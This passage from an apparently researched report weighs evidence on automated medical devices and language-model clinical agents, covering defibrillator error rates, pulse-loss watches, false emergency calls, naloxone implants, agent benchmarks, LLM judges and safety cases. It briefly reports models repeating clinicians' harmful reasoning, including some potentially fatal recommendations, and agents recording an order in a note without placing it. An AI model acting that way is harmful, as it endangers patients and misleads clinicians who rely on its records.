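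Chest compressions also distort the signal, but stopping them to analyse it deprives the brain of blood. Some newer defibrillators therefore analyse the rhythm during compressions. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports that one such system had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real resuscitations. Its first step, which runs during compressions, correctly ruled out a shock in only 86.5% of asystole cases, below the required goal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that the same algorithm needed a pause to confirm 27.7% of its analyses.

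These figures look good partly because of something the bystander does. She attaches the pads only to a person who has collapsed and doesn't respond. Suppose that bystanders use the device on 1,000 people in cardiac arrest, 300 of whom have a rhythm that needs a shock:

correct shocks = 0.949 × 300 = 285

wrong shocks = 0.007 × 700 = 5

About 98% of the shocks go to people who need them, and the other five go to people whose hearts had already stopped pumping. If a healthy person wore the defibrillator all day and it checked her once a minute with the same error rate, she would get about ten unnecessary shocks. The software's error rate is acceptable because a bystander chooses whom to attach the device to.

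### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator has to monitor the patient continuously, and the patient is usually awake when it delivers an unnecessary shock. Doctors do part of the job a bystander does with an external defibrillator by selecting, in advance, patients at high risk of a dangerous rhythm. Safety then depends heavily on two settings: the heart rate at which the device treats and how long it waits before treating.

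A fast heart rate is not always dangerous. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that in an earlier trial, MADIT II, rapid rhythms that started in the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate defibrillator shocks. Patients who had such shocks were twice as likely to die. This may be partly because people with these rhythms have sicker hearts, but a shock can also weaken the heart muscle or set off a new rhythm disturbance. Inappropriate shocks are also painful and can make patients anxious about the next one.

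Doctors used to program these devices to treat early because they assumed any delay was dangerous. The MADIT-RIT trial of 2012 tested that assumption by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups. One group had conventional settings. In the high-rate group, the device treated only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, after waiting 2.5 seconds. In the delayed group, it waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249. If a patient's heart raced at 180 beats a minute for 20 seconds and then settled by itself, neither new program would have treated it.

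*Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* reports that settings like these substantially reduce inappropriate treatment. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that patients with higher cutoffs had no significant difference in fainting and a lower risk of death. Delaying treatment therefore leads to deaths in ventricular fibrillation, but not in every fast rhythm. A short wait lets harmless episodes end before the device acts.

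*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that about 7% of patients with modern programming of their implantable defibrillators have an inappropriate shock within four years. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. Each year 3.5% had appropriate treatment and 2% had inappropriate treatment, so more than a third of the treatment was inappropriate. Doctors and patients accept that ratio because correct treatment can prevent a sudden death, and no deaths in the registry were attributed to the high cutoff.

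Many patients may not have these lower rates. According to the 2022 reprogramming study, far more people had devices that doctors had programmed before the trials than received new ones each year. An assessment of an implanted defibrillator therefore has to cover each patient's settings as well as the model.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* also proposes a phone app through which patients could confirm or stop treatment. Someone who can answer is not in ventricular fibrillation, so an answer is useful evidence. However, a conscious patient with another dangerous rhythm could still refuse a shock she needs.

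### Watches that detect a lost pulse

Google's Pixel Watch 3 already gives its wearer a chance to cancel. Its Loss of Pulse Detection feature received US clearance in February 2025, as Shi (2025) announced. Shah and Sunshine describe these stages:

1. A light sensor registers a sudden, large drop in the pulse at the wrist while the arm is still.
2. A trained model estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped.
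3. The watch switches on extra lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse.
4. It vibrates and shows a message, which the wearer can clear by tapping the screen or moving her arm.
5. If she doesn't respond, it adds a sound.
6. After 35 seconds without a response, it tries to call the emergency services and gives them the reason and her location.

Waiting for wearers to have cardiac arrests would have taken millions of person-years, so researchers first recorded the wrist signal of patients whose hearts doctors stopped briefly to test implanted defibrillators. Cutting off blood to a volunteer's wrist with a tourniquet produced a similar signal, so the team used tourniquets for most of the work.

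In results the team published in *Nature* in 2025, the watch detected about 67% of simulated arrests and made one unintended call in more than 21 person-years of wear. A summary of the maker's evidence from FDA (2025) gives a sensitivity of 69.3%, or 64.5% after adjusting for simulated collapses. A watch that misses about a third of arrests is still useful to wearers who would otherwise have no detector, but they shouldn't treat it as a reason to stay alone.

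Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, compared this watch with two research systems. They also estimated how many of the research systems' false alarms would remain if wearers had 20 seconds to cancel:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms per wearer per year | Remaining after a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEART-SAFE | 90.3% | 511 | 2.0 (20 seconds, estimated) |
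| DETECT | 98% | 526 | 2.1 (20 seconds, estimated) |
| Google | 67% | 1.4 | Under 0.05 (35 seconds, from the 21 person-years) |

Google accepted more missed cardiac arrests in exchange for far fewer false alarms. Hup and colleagues suspect that even two false alarms a year per wearer would be too many for emergency services, so a countdown alone can't make up for an inaccurate detector.

A countdown also delays help. In the Hup study, 25 people wore watches that sounded or vibrated at random times. They cancelled 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. Because each extra 10 seconds lowers the chance of survival by about 1%, the researchers recommend a countdown much shorter than Google's 35 seconds. A shorter countdown may be right for daytime use, but a sleeping wearer may need the full 35 seconds. The participants were awake throughout the test, knew alarms were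 coming and could win money for quick responses.

Tests on simulated arrests leave another doubt, because real arrests don't always begin suddenly. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, tested the DETECT wristband on intensive-care patients who were expected to die. It detected all 23 arrests in the final test group, many after a gradual fall in blood pressure, with one false alert in 172.5 hours. At that rate, someone who wore it all year would have about 50 false alerts, and possibly more, since these patients were sedated and lying still. Edgar and colleagues note that the 2025 European resuscitation guidelines recommend wearable detection only within formal research programmes, although Google's watch was by then on sale.

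By a rough calculation, the Google feature might detect 170 to 335 of the 250 to 500 unwitnessed cardiac arrests expected each year among a million people wearing the watch, and it would make about 13,300 calls. The number of calls is based on FDA's summary, which reports one call for every 75 person-years of everyday use and does not separate real emergencies from false alarms. The number of arrests is based on Edgar and colleagues, who put the rate of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, with roughly half unwitnessed.

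In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one. If every detected wearer's chance of survival rose by the full 16 percentage points, the watch would save 27 to 54 lives a year, or one for every 250 to 500 calls. The true benefit is probably smaller, because a witness can start compressions at once, whereas an ambulance crew called by a watch still has to travel and get through a locked door. The feature is also off by default and isn't meant for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, who would need it most. Even so, a few hundred calls for each life saved seems reasonable if dispatchers can deal with most of them quickly.

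### What false calls do to dispatch centres

Crash detection shows how quickly the burden of false calls can grow when many come from the same place. Apple's version calls the emergency services if the user doesn't respond within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors (2023). Skiers often fall or stop suddenly, and a skier with a phone inside a padded jacket may not notice the countdown. iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reports that one Colorado dispatch centre received 71 automatic calls from skiers in a weekend, none for a real emergency. If a skier didn't answer the return call, ski patrollers went to look.

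Small dispatch centres have little spare capacity for false automatic calls. Cook County, Minnesota, has about 5,200 residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who also looks after the county's inmates. Staff there had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls, an official told Fox Business (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). Waukesha County, Wisconsin, reported more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025).

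A false call doesn't harm the skier, but it may harm someone else, such as a man having a stroke who can't cancel the false call and whose own call waits while the dispatcher rings the skier back. A manufacturer that counts only harm to its own customers will therefore underestimate the risk. 9to5Mac's *Apple and others need to consult emergency services over automatic SOS calls* reports that EENA, which represents more than 1,500 emergency services, has asked device makers to consult those services before they launch automatic calling. EENA also welcomed the technology's successes, including a watch that called for help after an 80-year-old woman fell while alone at home in Germany.

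People also make many false calls. New car models in Britain must have eCall, which phones the emergency services after a serious crash or when somebody presses a button. RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about three quarters of the button calls in 2024 were false, compared with about a third of the automatic ones. The automatic system does better because an airbag going off often triggers it, and that is much stronger evidence of a crash than a sudden stop. However, Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) cites reports from control centres in Bavaria that more than 90% of automatic calls are false, and attributes much of the problem to phones and watches.

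Crashes can also happen where nobody sees them. In Cardiff in 2023, a car left the road and hit trees, and nobody found it for 46 hours. Three of the five people inside died. The RAC Foundation's report lists this among the crashes in which eCall would probably have made a significant difference. But up to four million British vehicles have early versions of eCall that rely on 2G and 3G phone networks, which operators are switching off. When those networks close, these vehicles may detect a crash but be unable to call anyone.

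### Automatic naloxone after an overdose

Opioids such as fentanyl can stop a person breathing, and naloxone temporarily reverses their effect. Many people overdose alone, and *Hypoxia driven opioid targeted automated device for overdose rescue* (Imtiaz, Bandoian and Santoro, 2021) points out that someone who loses consciousness can't inject herself. The premises about delay and the absence of help are therefore as strong here as in an unwitnessed cardiac arrest. The other two premises are harder to support, because the machine gives a drug as well as calling for help.

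*An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes the Naloximeter, an implant for people recovering from opioid addiction. It shines red and infrared light into the tissue to measure oxygen. Every 10 seconds, the software checks four signs of an overdose, including how fast oxygen is falling. If all four persist for 30 seconds, or 60 when the person seems asleep, a warning appears on their phone. If they don't cancel within 10 seconds, the implant releases naloxone and the phone alerts the emergency services.

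The researchers tested the device only in rats and pigs. In one freely moving pig, the warning came 67 seconds after a dose of fentanyl and the rescue began 10 seconds later. Rats with the device recovered in about 4.5 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for rats that received no naloxone. In another pig, the device released naloxone under the skin instead of into a vein. It detected the overdose promptly, but the drug reached the blood too slowly and the researchers had to step in.

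There is much less evidence about false alarms. The software gave no false warning while one healthy pig moved about for 24 hours, although the pig's oxygen reading approached dangerous levels several times. One day without a false warning is compatible with a true rate of up to three a day. Ciatti and colleagues say researchers still need to study false alarms in humans, particularly when something other than an overdose interferes with breathing.

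Tests of other detectors in people suggest how hard this will be. *Digital biomarker applications across the spectrum of opioid use disorder* describes a phone that used sound waves to detect when opioids had stopped someone's breathing, with 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In a separate study, 16 people who used opioids wore a breathing sensor for about 1,600 hours and reported five overdoses. If software as accurate as the phone's had checked them once an hour, including once during each overdose, it would probably have caught all five and raised 32 false alarms. Only about 13% of its alarms would have been correct, even in a group with very frequent overdoses.

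An unneeded dose of naloxone does little to a person who has taken no opioids. It may put someone dependent on opioids into sudden withdrawal, with vomiting and agitation, and a patient who takes them for severe pain may lose that relief. These effects are usually much less serious than an untreated overdose. An unneeded release could also empty the implant, leaving no naloxone for a real overdose until somebody refills or replaces it.

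Letting the person cancel an alert works less well for an overdose than for a lost pulse. A wearer who taps her watch has shown that her heart is pumping, but a person who has just taken fentanyl may dismiss a warning and stop breathing two minutes later. The software would therefore have to resume monitoring immediately after every cancellation. False alarms are likely at night, when 10 seconds is very little time to wake up and find a phone.

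Naloxone can't replace the emergency call, because it may wear off before the opioid does and fentanyl often requires several doses. The Naloximeter, an implant, relies on a phone to make the call, and its battery lasts about a week. Its developers say that a version for patients would need to analyse the data inside the implant in case the connection is lost. *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (Chan, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a device with sensors and an injector worn outside the body, which avoids surgery but means the wearer could leave it at home on the day of a relapse.

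On this evidence, an automatic call for a suspected overdose is much easier to justify than an automatic injection. Researchers could first test the detector where trained staff can treat an overdose. *Overdose Detection Among High-Risk Opioid Users Via a Wearable Chest Sensor* sets out such a study in a supervised injecting facility. With staff watching, researchers can count missed overdoses and false alarms without letting the machine inject anyone. They would still need to check the results in people at home, who spend much of their time asleep and may go weeks without using opioids.

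## What counts as evidence that an agent is safe

Researchers usually begin testing a medical agent where its mistakes can't hurt anyone, then move closer to real care. At each step they answer questions that earlier tests left open, but the tests take longer and errors become more dangerous.

### From test cases to randomised trials

| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
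|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The system answers written questions | Whether it knows what to do, even in rare emergencies | Whether it would get the facts from a real patient |
| Simulation | The system acts on a simulated patient or a copy of a records system | Whether a series of actions works, and what happens when something fails | Anything that the simulator leaves out |
| Review of past records | The system processes real patients' old records | How it copes with messy data | What would have happened if someone had followed its advice |
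| Silent trial | The system runs on live patient data, but the people giving care can't see its output | Its accuracy with current patients and equipment | How staff and patients would respond |
| Supervised use | Clinicians see the output and can reject it | How people use it, and which errors they catch | How safe it would be without them |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides which patients get the system | Whether patients do better or worse because of it | Harms too rare to appear in the trial |

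Test cases are easy to run and can include dangerous situations that a clinic might see once in ten years. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes RxQA, a set of 600 questions about medicines. On the harder questions, Google's medical AI system AMIE outscored primary care physicians 58% to 48%, even when the physicians could look things up. But each question already contained the facts needed to answer it, whereas an agent that renews prescriptions has to get those facts from a patient who may not know which ones matter.

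Simulation lets the system act during testing. Insulin controllers, for example, are tested on virtual patients. For language-model agents, researchers usually build a copy of a hospital's electronic records, where the agent can look up test results and place orders that no pharmacy will fill. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks set in this kind of environment, based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists.

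Testing an agent on past patient records exposes it to the disorder of real care. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave a language model the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly found no problem in 59 of the other 71. But its full review, including what to do, was right for only 46.9% of patients. For a frail woman of 80 who had stopped several heart medicines nine months earlier, it recommended restarting all of them. For another patient, it mistook two strengths of ramipril, prescribed together to make up the intended dose, for an accidental duplicate. An agent that renews prescriptions could easily make either mistake.

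The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, so 46.9% is not an estimate for ordinary ones. Doctors changed patients' medicines about as often after reviews that found no problem as after reviews that found one. The researchers therefore couldn't determine the right answers from the records alone and needed a clinician to judge each case.

A silent trial can reveal problems that testing on old records misses. A finished record may contain a blood result that arrived at 11 am, but a system running live at 10 am does not have it yet. Edgar and colleagues' test of the DETECT wristband in intensive care was close to a silent trial. Doctors were withdrawing life support from the patients, so an alert would not have changed their care.

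Renewal agents can't be completely silent because they have to interview the patient. The developer can still hide the agent's decision from the physician until the physician has decided independently. That would be a fair test of the decision, although the agent's questions might prompt the patient to tell the physician something new.

Supervised use tests the system and its users together. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a language-model program that checked clinicians' work at clinics in Nairobi. According to a summary by Normand and colleagues, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and the study's researchers found no case in which its advice caused harm. The clinicians could ignore bad advice, so these results don't show that the program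 could safely treat patients by itself.

Supervision can also reduce a system's benefits. Wu and colleagues gave written cases to 101 generalist physicians and randomly varied whether they could use AI. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out its good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

A randomised trial that measures patient outcomes is the best way to find out whether a system helps patients. MADIT-RIT compared patients whose implanted defibrillators had different settings, and showed that waiting longer before treating a fast rhythm was better. Bench tests could not have revealed this, because the devices were detecting fast rhythms as designed.

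The evidence for language models is weaker. The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues did not treat real patients. The Nairobi study included real patients, but the differences in the outcomes those patients reported soon afterwards were small enough to be due to chance.

Even a good randomised trial doesn't replace the other kinds of evidence. If an agent makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 patients will probably miss it, but a tester who suspects the error can write a test for it in an afternoon.

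### Why agreement with physicians is a weak measure

Many studies of medical AI measure how often the system agrees with a physician. This is convenient because researchers don't have to follow the patients or establish the right answer, but an agreement rate doesn't show which disagreements are dangerous.

In the NHS study, a clinician graded the model's failures by the harm that would result if someone followed its advice without checking. About 48% would have caused no harm and 44% only mild harm. The most serious failure was advice to stop verapamil immediately, because the model had not accounted for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. In an agreement rate, that failure would count the same as a needless query about ramipril.

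Using agreement as a measure also assumes that the physician is correct, although physicians often disagree with each other. In the Nairobi study, two physicians who rated the same treatment gave ratings within one point of each other only 67.1% of the time. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of 0.223, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

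A system may agree with a physician because it has copied the physician's mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a clinician's faulty reasoning to cases. OpenAI's GPT-5, on a high setting, repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations and 25.9% of those that could have caused death. A renewal agent starts from a physician's prescription, so it could also copy a physician's mistake.

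Clinicians can also copy the model. The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's answers before judging each patient, and agreed with it 95.7% of the time on whether there was a problem. The researchers estimated that answers from a second run of the model would have matched the clinician's judgements at most 87.8% of the time. So some of the original agreement probably came from the clinician following the particular answer on the screen.

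### Doctronic's 99.2%

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 consecutive urgent-care patients from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first had a text conversation with Doctronic's AI, which wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then received the note and saw the patient by video. An OpenAI model compared the AI's plan with the clinician's and rated them compatible in 496 cases (99.2%).

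The study supported Doctronic's application to Utah and convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

The instructions to the judging model make the figure hard to apply to renewals. They allowed compatible plans to differ in "specific medications, dosages, or techniques" if the overall approach was the same, and gave ibuprofen and naproxen as an example. That may be reasonable for a sore back, but the drug and dose are most of the decision in a renewal, and an agent that renewed the wrong dose of amlodipine could still count as agreeing with the physician.

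The study's score can hide gaps in the AI's information, as one of its examples shows. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The AI rated a virus as the most likely cause and suggested amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep throat, a bacterial infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the mother for it. The judge called the two plans compatible, although the AI's note was missing the daughter's diagnosis, an important fact.

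In the other example, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI recommended urine tests and scans to look for kidney stones or a kidney infection, while the clinician advised her to take ibuprofen and watch for symptoms. This counted as a disagreement about treatment, yet a physician who reviewed the case preferred the AI's note.

That physician reviewed 97 cases in which the leading diagnoses differed, and preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. This is some evidence in the AI's favour, though the physician could tell which notes the AI had written. The review did not cover cases with matching diagnoses, so it could not find mistakes that the AI and the clinician shared.

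Easy cases can also raise an agreement rate. Sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common conditions in the study, and the judging model rated only 3% of cases, about 15, as highly complex. If all four incompatible plans were among those 15, agreement on complex cases would be only 73%. Hayat and colleagues don't report how complex those four cases were. The judge also gave the paired notes an average of 6.1 out of 10 for how similarly a physician would understand the patient from each, which is much less impressive than the 99.2% agreement on plans.

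The researchers, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy" and that seeing the AI's note first may have influenced the clinicians. A better test for Utah would use real renewal requests, including many that a careful physician would refuse. Physicians would decide before seeing the agent's answer, and researchers would grade the disagreements by harm and follow the patients afterwards.

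### Benchmarks in which agents place orders

A benchmark for agents needs to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. MedAgentBench (2025) has 300 tasks written by physicians, such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering a replacement dose if it is low. Most tasks need only one main step. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a slightly enlarged version. They passed 48% and 45% of their runs.

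PhysicianBench has longer tasks, averaging 27 actions. An agent might have to search a patient's history, work out a risk score, prescribe a drug and write a note. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%.

An agent fails one of these tasks if it misses any of about seven checkpoints, so GPT-5.5's 54% failure rate doesn't mean that it would harm 54% of patients. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks if its failures were independent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached the wrong conclusion. They more often left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

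Another common failure was writing the correct action in the patient's note without placing the order. A doctor who read the note could think the patient was already getting the drug, which might be worse than having no note.

*HealthCraft* (2026) tests agents on emergency medicine and fails any attempt that breaks a critical safety rule. Claude passed about a quarter of its attempts and GPT-5.4 about an eighth. A third of attempts included a safety-critical violation.

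| Test | Task | Best score | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 300 short tasks in a records system | 48%, for the better of Ghafouri's two models | Not measured |
| PhysicianBench | 100 long tasks based on consultations | 46% | Not measured |
| HealthCraft | 195 emergency tasks | About 25% | Critical safety violation in one attempt in three |
| NHS medication reviews | Finding and fixing problems for 277 patients | 46.9% fully correct | One potentially severe failure |

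The last column is the most useful for a safety decision but has the least data. Even the HealthCraft figure counts broken rules, some of which might not injure a real patient. PhysicianBench and HealthCraft date from May 2026, so newer models may do better. However, a higher completion rate would not by itself show that the remaining failures were harmless.

### What makes language-model agents hard to test

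Checking only an agent's final answer can miss an unsafe shortcut, such as ordering potassium without looking at the patient's latest blood test.

Ghafouri tested whether other language models would notice such shortcuts. She copied records of correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and put one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six models judged the originals and the copies separately. The test needed the originals because a judge that called every run unsafe would catch every error but be useless.

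Judges who saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when both gave the same answer, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. When they saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, they became much better at finding errors, and false alarms fell to 6–8%. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 runs that were missing a laboratory check. Together, the judges and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record caught 97% of the errors.

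Ghafouri's results are a good reason to doubt evaluations like Doctronic's, even though artificial errors may be easier to find than natural ones and no clinician had reviewed her harm ratings. Doctronic's judging model compared two finished notes, so it could not detect whether the AI had skipped a question that would have changed its plan.

Tools can also fail during a task. Suppose an agent sends a prescription and the connection times out before a reply arrives. Resending the prescription could give the patient a double supply if the pharmacy received the first order, but moving on would leave the patient without medicine if it didn't. The agent sees the same error message in both cases, so it has to check the pharmacy's record before it acts.

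*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tests agents with failures of this kind and checks the patient's record as well as the agent's answer. It also counts runs in which the agent never reached the faulty tool, because leaving them out would let an agent improve its apparent recovery rate by failing earlier.

An agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. GPT-5.5 completed 57% of the PhysicianBench tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 28% on all three. In the NHS study, researchers ran the model ten times on each patient's record, and the results were highly consistent for only 14% of patients. Testers therefore have to repeat each case and report the worst results as well as the average, because the agent usually gets only one attempt with a real patient.

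A model update can invalidate earlier test results. On PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 29%, slightly lower than the older Opus 4.6. Scores changed more within some specialties from one version to the next, rising from 28% to 39% in cardiology and falling from 39% to 22% in immunology and infectious diseases. Each specialty had few tasks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, a hospital that relied on the overall score could miss a change that matters for its own patients.

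A developer can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same cases and have clinicians examine every decision that changed. This is quicker than testing the new version from scratch, but it misses new errors in situations the cases don't cover. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and found only 14 that were mainly about whether an agent stays safe over time.

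### What a record without errors can show

Suppose that an agent handles 250 renewals and reviewers find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the agent may have been lucky. If the chance of a serious error in each case is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

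(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit for the error rate | Errors per 100,000 cases at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

If the true rate of serious errors were above 1.2%, a run of 250 cases would include at least one more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below that limit, but 250 cases without a serious error can't show that it is. Utah also chose 250 cases for the first stage of its physician review. A limit of 1.2% might be acceptable if the error briefly delays a patient's tablets, but it would be far too high if the error causes a fatal bleed.

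In Doctronic's study, Hayat and colleagues found no hallucinations in 500 cases, where a hallucination is a diagnosis or treatment that the patient's conversation did not support. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the hallucination rate, close to the 0.7% they report.

One serious error in n cases raises the upper limit on the true error rate to about 4.7 ÷ n. An agent with one error in 1,000 cases could have a true rate of up to 0.47%, and it would need a total of about 1,600 cases, with no further error, to bring the limit back to 0.3%.

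The formula holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, 250 cases provide as much evidence as 125, and the limit doubles to 2.4%. Reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions, because a patient who needed a kidney test but didn't get one may not become ill until months after the renewal.

It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the agent misreads labels from one pharmacy chain, a thousand renewals with bottles from other chains would not reveal the fault, and many of that chain's customers could later get the wrong dose. Averages across drugs have a similar weakness. If 250 error-free renewals cover 50 drugs equally, each drug has only five cases, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that drug.

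The agent also has to stay the same while the evidence is collected. If a developer collects 30,000 clean cases split evenly across four versions of the model, the current version has only 7,500. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 1 in 2,500, unless the developer can show that the earlier results still apply.

Developers also need to decide in advance when to start and stop counting cases. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of completing 250 cases without an error. If the developer discards each failed batch of 250 and tries again, the agent will more likely than not produce an error-free batch within nine attempts, even though it has not improved.

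Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of work. Physicians would need 1,000 hours to review 30,000 cases at two minutes each, and reviews that quick might miss many of the errors they are meant to count. A developer can reduce this work by preventing the worst errors in other ways, such as by keeping high-risk drugs off the list the agent can renew.

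## The safety case as an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose that reviewers have found no serious error in 3,000 amlodipine renewals by an AI agent, that the agent can't renew the most dangerous medicines, and that a pharmacist sees every renewal. Each fact is reassuring, but the safety case must also include the reasons why together they make the agent safe enough to use.

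*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own major accidents. The regulator sets a safety goal, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show how it meets that goal. This suits new technology, because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

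### The parts of a safety case

A small example for the renewal agent has all five parts:

- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false: the agent wrongly renews amlodipine for no more than one patient in 1,000.
- The context is where the claim is meant to hold: adults in Utah whose dose has not changed for six months, using one version of the software.
- The evidence is a physician's review of 3,000 such renewals, which found none that were wrong.
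- The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim: 3,000 cases without an error put the upper limit at about one in 1,000, and future patients will resemble the ones in the review.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, in this case that the physician noticed every wrong renewal.

If the physician missed some, the evidence would no longer support the claim.

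A file of test reports could contain the same 3,000 cases, but its readers would have to guess what the cases were supposed to prove, and might not notice that nobody had tested patients who take a second blood-pressure drug. The developer of a safety case must divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly, which makes unsupported claims easy to see. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims to evidence and marks unfinished claims with a diamond. A regulator or independent assessor then examines the case and may approve the system, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues describe in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*.

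### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. A developer could apply these stages to the part of a renewal agent that reads the drug's name and strength from a photograph of the bottle.

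1. **Scoping.** Engineers start with the hazards to the patient and decide what the component must do to control them. An old label could lead to an old dose, so the agent needs to know the drug and strength on the bottle and compare them with the current prescription. Because that comparison would catch some misread labels, the requirement on the label reader can be less strict.
2. **Safety requirements.** Engineers turn the need into something they can measure, such as misreading the strength on no more than one legible label in 10,000. AMLAS always asks for robustness as well as performance, so the reader also has to cope with glare and curved bottles. The limit on reading 5 mg as 10 mg should be stricter than the limit on asking for another photograph.
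3. **Data.** The photographs have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They should come from pharmacies that the patients use and cover every drug and strength on the agent's list. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%). In another project, a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the images instead of taking a majority vote.
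4. **Model learning.** Developers train several versions, compare them on test data they kept aside, and record why they chose one.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on photographs that the developers have never seen. Every safety requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof. If the developers could see these photographs, they might fix the model's errors on them without making it better at reading labels in general.
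6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the model to the rest of the agent, test the whole system in realistic situations and plan for the errors they expect. They also monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages, for instance by watching for a pharmacy that changes its label design. They repeat this stage for every update.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the reader fails verification on glossy labels, the developer may need more photographs of them or a rule that rejects them.

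AMLAS is a lot of work for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that detects pedestrians and brakes a car, describes AMLAS as producing 34 separate items of evidence. The method mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, so it suits the label reader but not the language model that interviews the patient. A company that buys a general-purpose language model usually can't inspect its training data and so can't complete much of the third stage.

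### York's study of an infusion pump

AMLAS starts from hazards to the patient that have already been identified. York researchers and an English hospital looked for such hazards in intensive care by considering what would happen if an infusion pump could adjust drugs by itself. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes the three methods they used. The first predicts the mistakes people could make at each step, and the second is NHS Digital's approach to clinical risk. The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), maps the activities in a process and shows how a variation in one affects the others.

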